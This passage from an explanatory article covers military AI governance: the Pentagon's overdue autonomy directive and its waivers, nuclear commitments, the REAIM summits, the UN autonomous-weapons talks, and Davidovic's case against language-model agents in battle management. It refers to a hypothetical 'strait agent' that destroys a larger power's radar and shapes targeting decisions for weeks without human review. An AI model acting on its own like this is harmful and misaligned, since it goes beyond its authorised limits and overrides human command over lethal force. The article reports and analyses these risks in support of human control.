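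In his June memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The new version was still not public in late September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a "succession of individuals" who hold authority. A strict reading of that definition leaves no place in the chain for an agent that issues orders on its own. The new directive, and perhaps a classified annex that Trump also ordered, will determine whether the Pentagon reads it that way.

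The department can waive parts of its own rules. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has tightened its oversight of this power, and Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* deals with notification of such waivers. In January, Hegseth also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law, which could in principle include much of the directive. A Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The panel's approval doesn't make them law, but limits set by Congress would be harder to waive during a campaign.

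### Nuclear weapons, REAIM and the UN talks

Governments have gone furthest in limiting AI's authority over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to keeping people in control of every action critical to a decision to use them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control that decision. Guidance attached to a 2024 memorandum from Biden's administration had also barred American agencies from using AI to remove people from the steps that lead to a president's nuclear decision, but Trump rescinded both documents in June. By then Congress had put a similar principle into the defence act for 2025 as a statement of policy.

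These commitments are valuable, but in a conventional campaign they cover only the last step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. The strait agent could destroy the larger power's radar without involving any nuclear decision. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that human judgment is losing ground even in the nuclear domain, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. He also pointed to an American proposal in September for the United States and China to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. That could help with the earlier steps, if someone in the coalition realised what had happened and told the larger power.

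REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. The summits cover military AI in general, including planning software. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and the United States and China were not among them. None of the REAIM texts is legally binding.

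Binding rules are more likely to come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, recently in a group of government experts. In September the group agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

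The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text over about 15 hours at the end of the talks. According to Segye Ilbo's account of that article, they removed requirements that AI weapons be predictable and reliable and that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The *Post* noted that the deleted passages resembled parts of the Pentagon's own directive. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN didn't answer the *Post*'s questions.

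The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. A month before the conference, 163 states voted in the General Assembly to call for negotiations on one. About 100 countries pressed for binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

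Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the strait agent. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has campaigned for such a treaty, notes that a system using AI only for navigation or intelligence analysis isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. The committee's central question is who decides to use force, and in a campaign the agent could influence that decision for weeks while someone else made it.

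### Davidovic's two options

Davidovic thinks the main weakness of both the UN talks and REAIM is that they call for human judgment when people deploy a weapon, or just before, while agents replace human judgment in the earlier work of deciding what the data mean. An officer can therefore meet the requirement at launch after an agent has already made most of the important decisions.

Davidovic concludes that agents built on language models can't be justified in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. A government ban on using them to merge battlefield data and manage battles would follow from her argument, but she rejects it as unrealistic and turns to reducing the risks as the next best strategy.

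Her description of the market shows why few governments would sign a ban. Armed forces have more sensor data than their staffs can process, and she thinks these agents are probably the best solution. Companies are already building, testing or selling them, and defence ministries have announced plans to use them. A government that gave them up would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

Compliance would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles and look for test sites, but a headquarters with three narrow tools looks much the same from outside as one with a general agent. A staff could turn the tools into an agent overnight with a script like the one the tired officer wrote in the strait.
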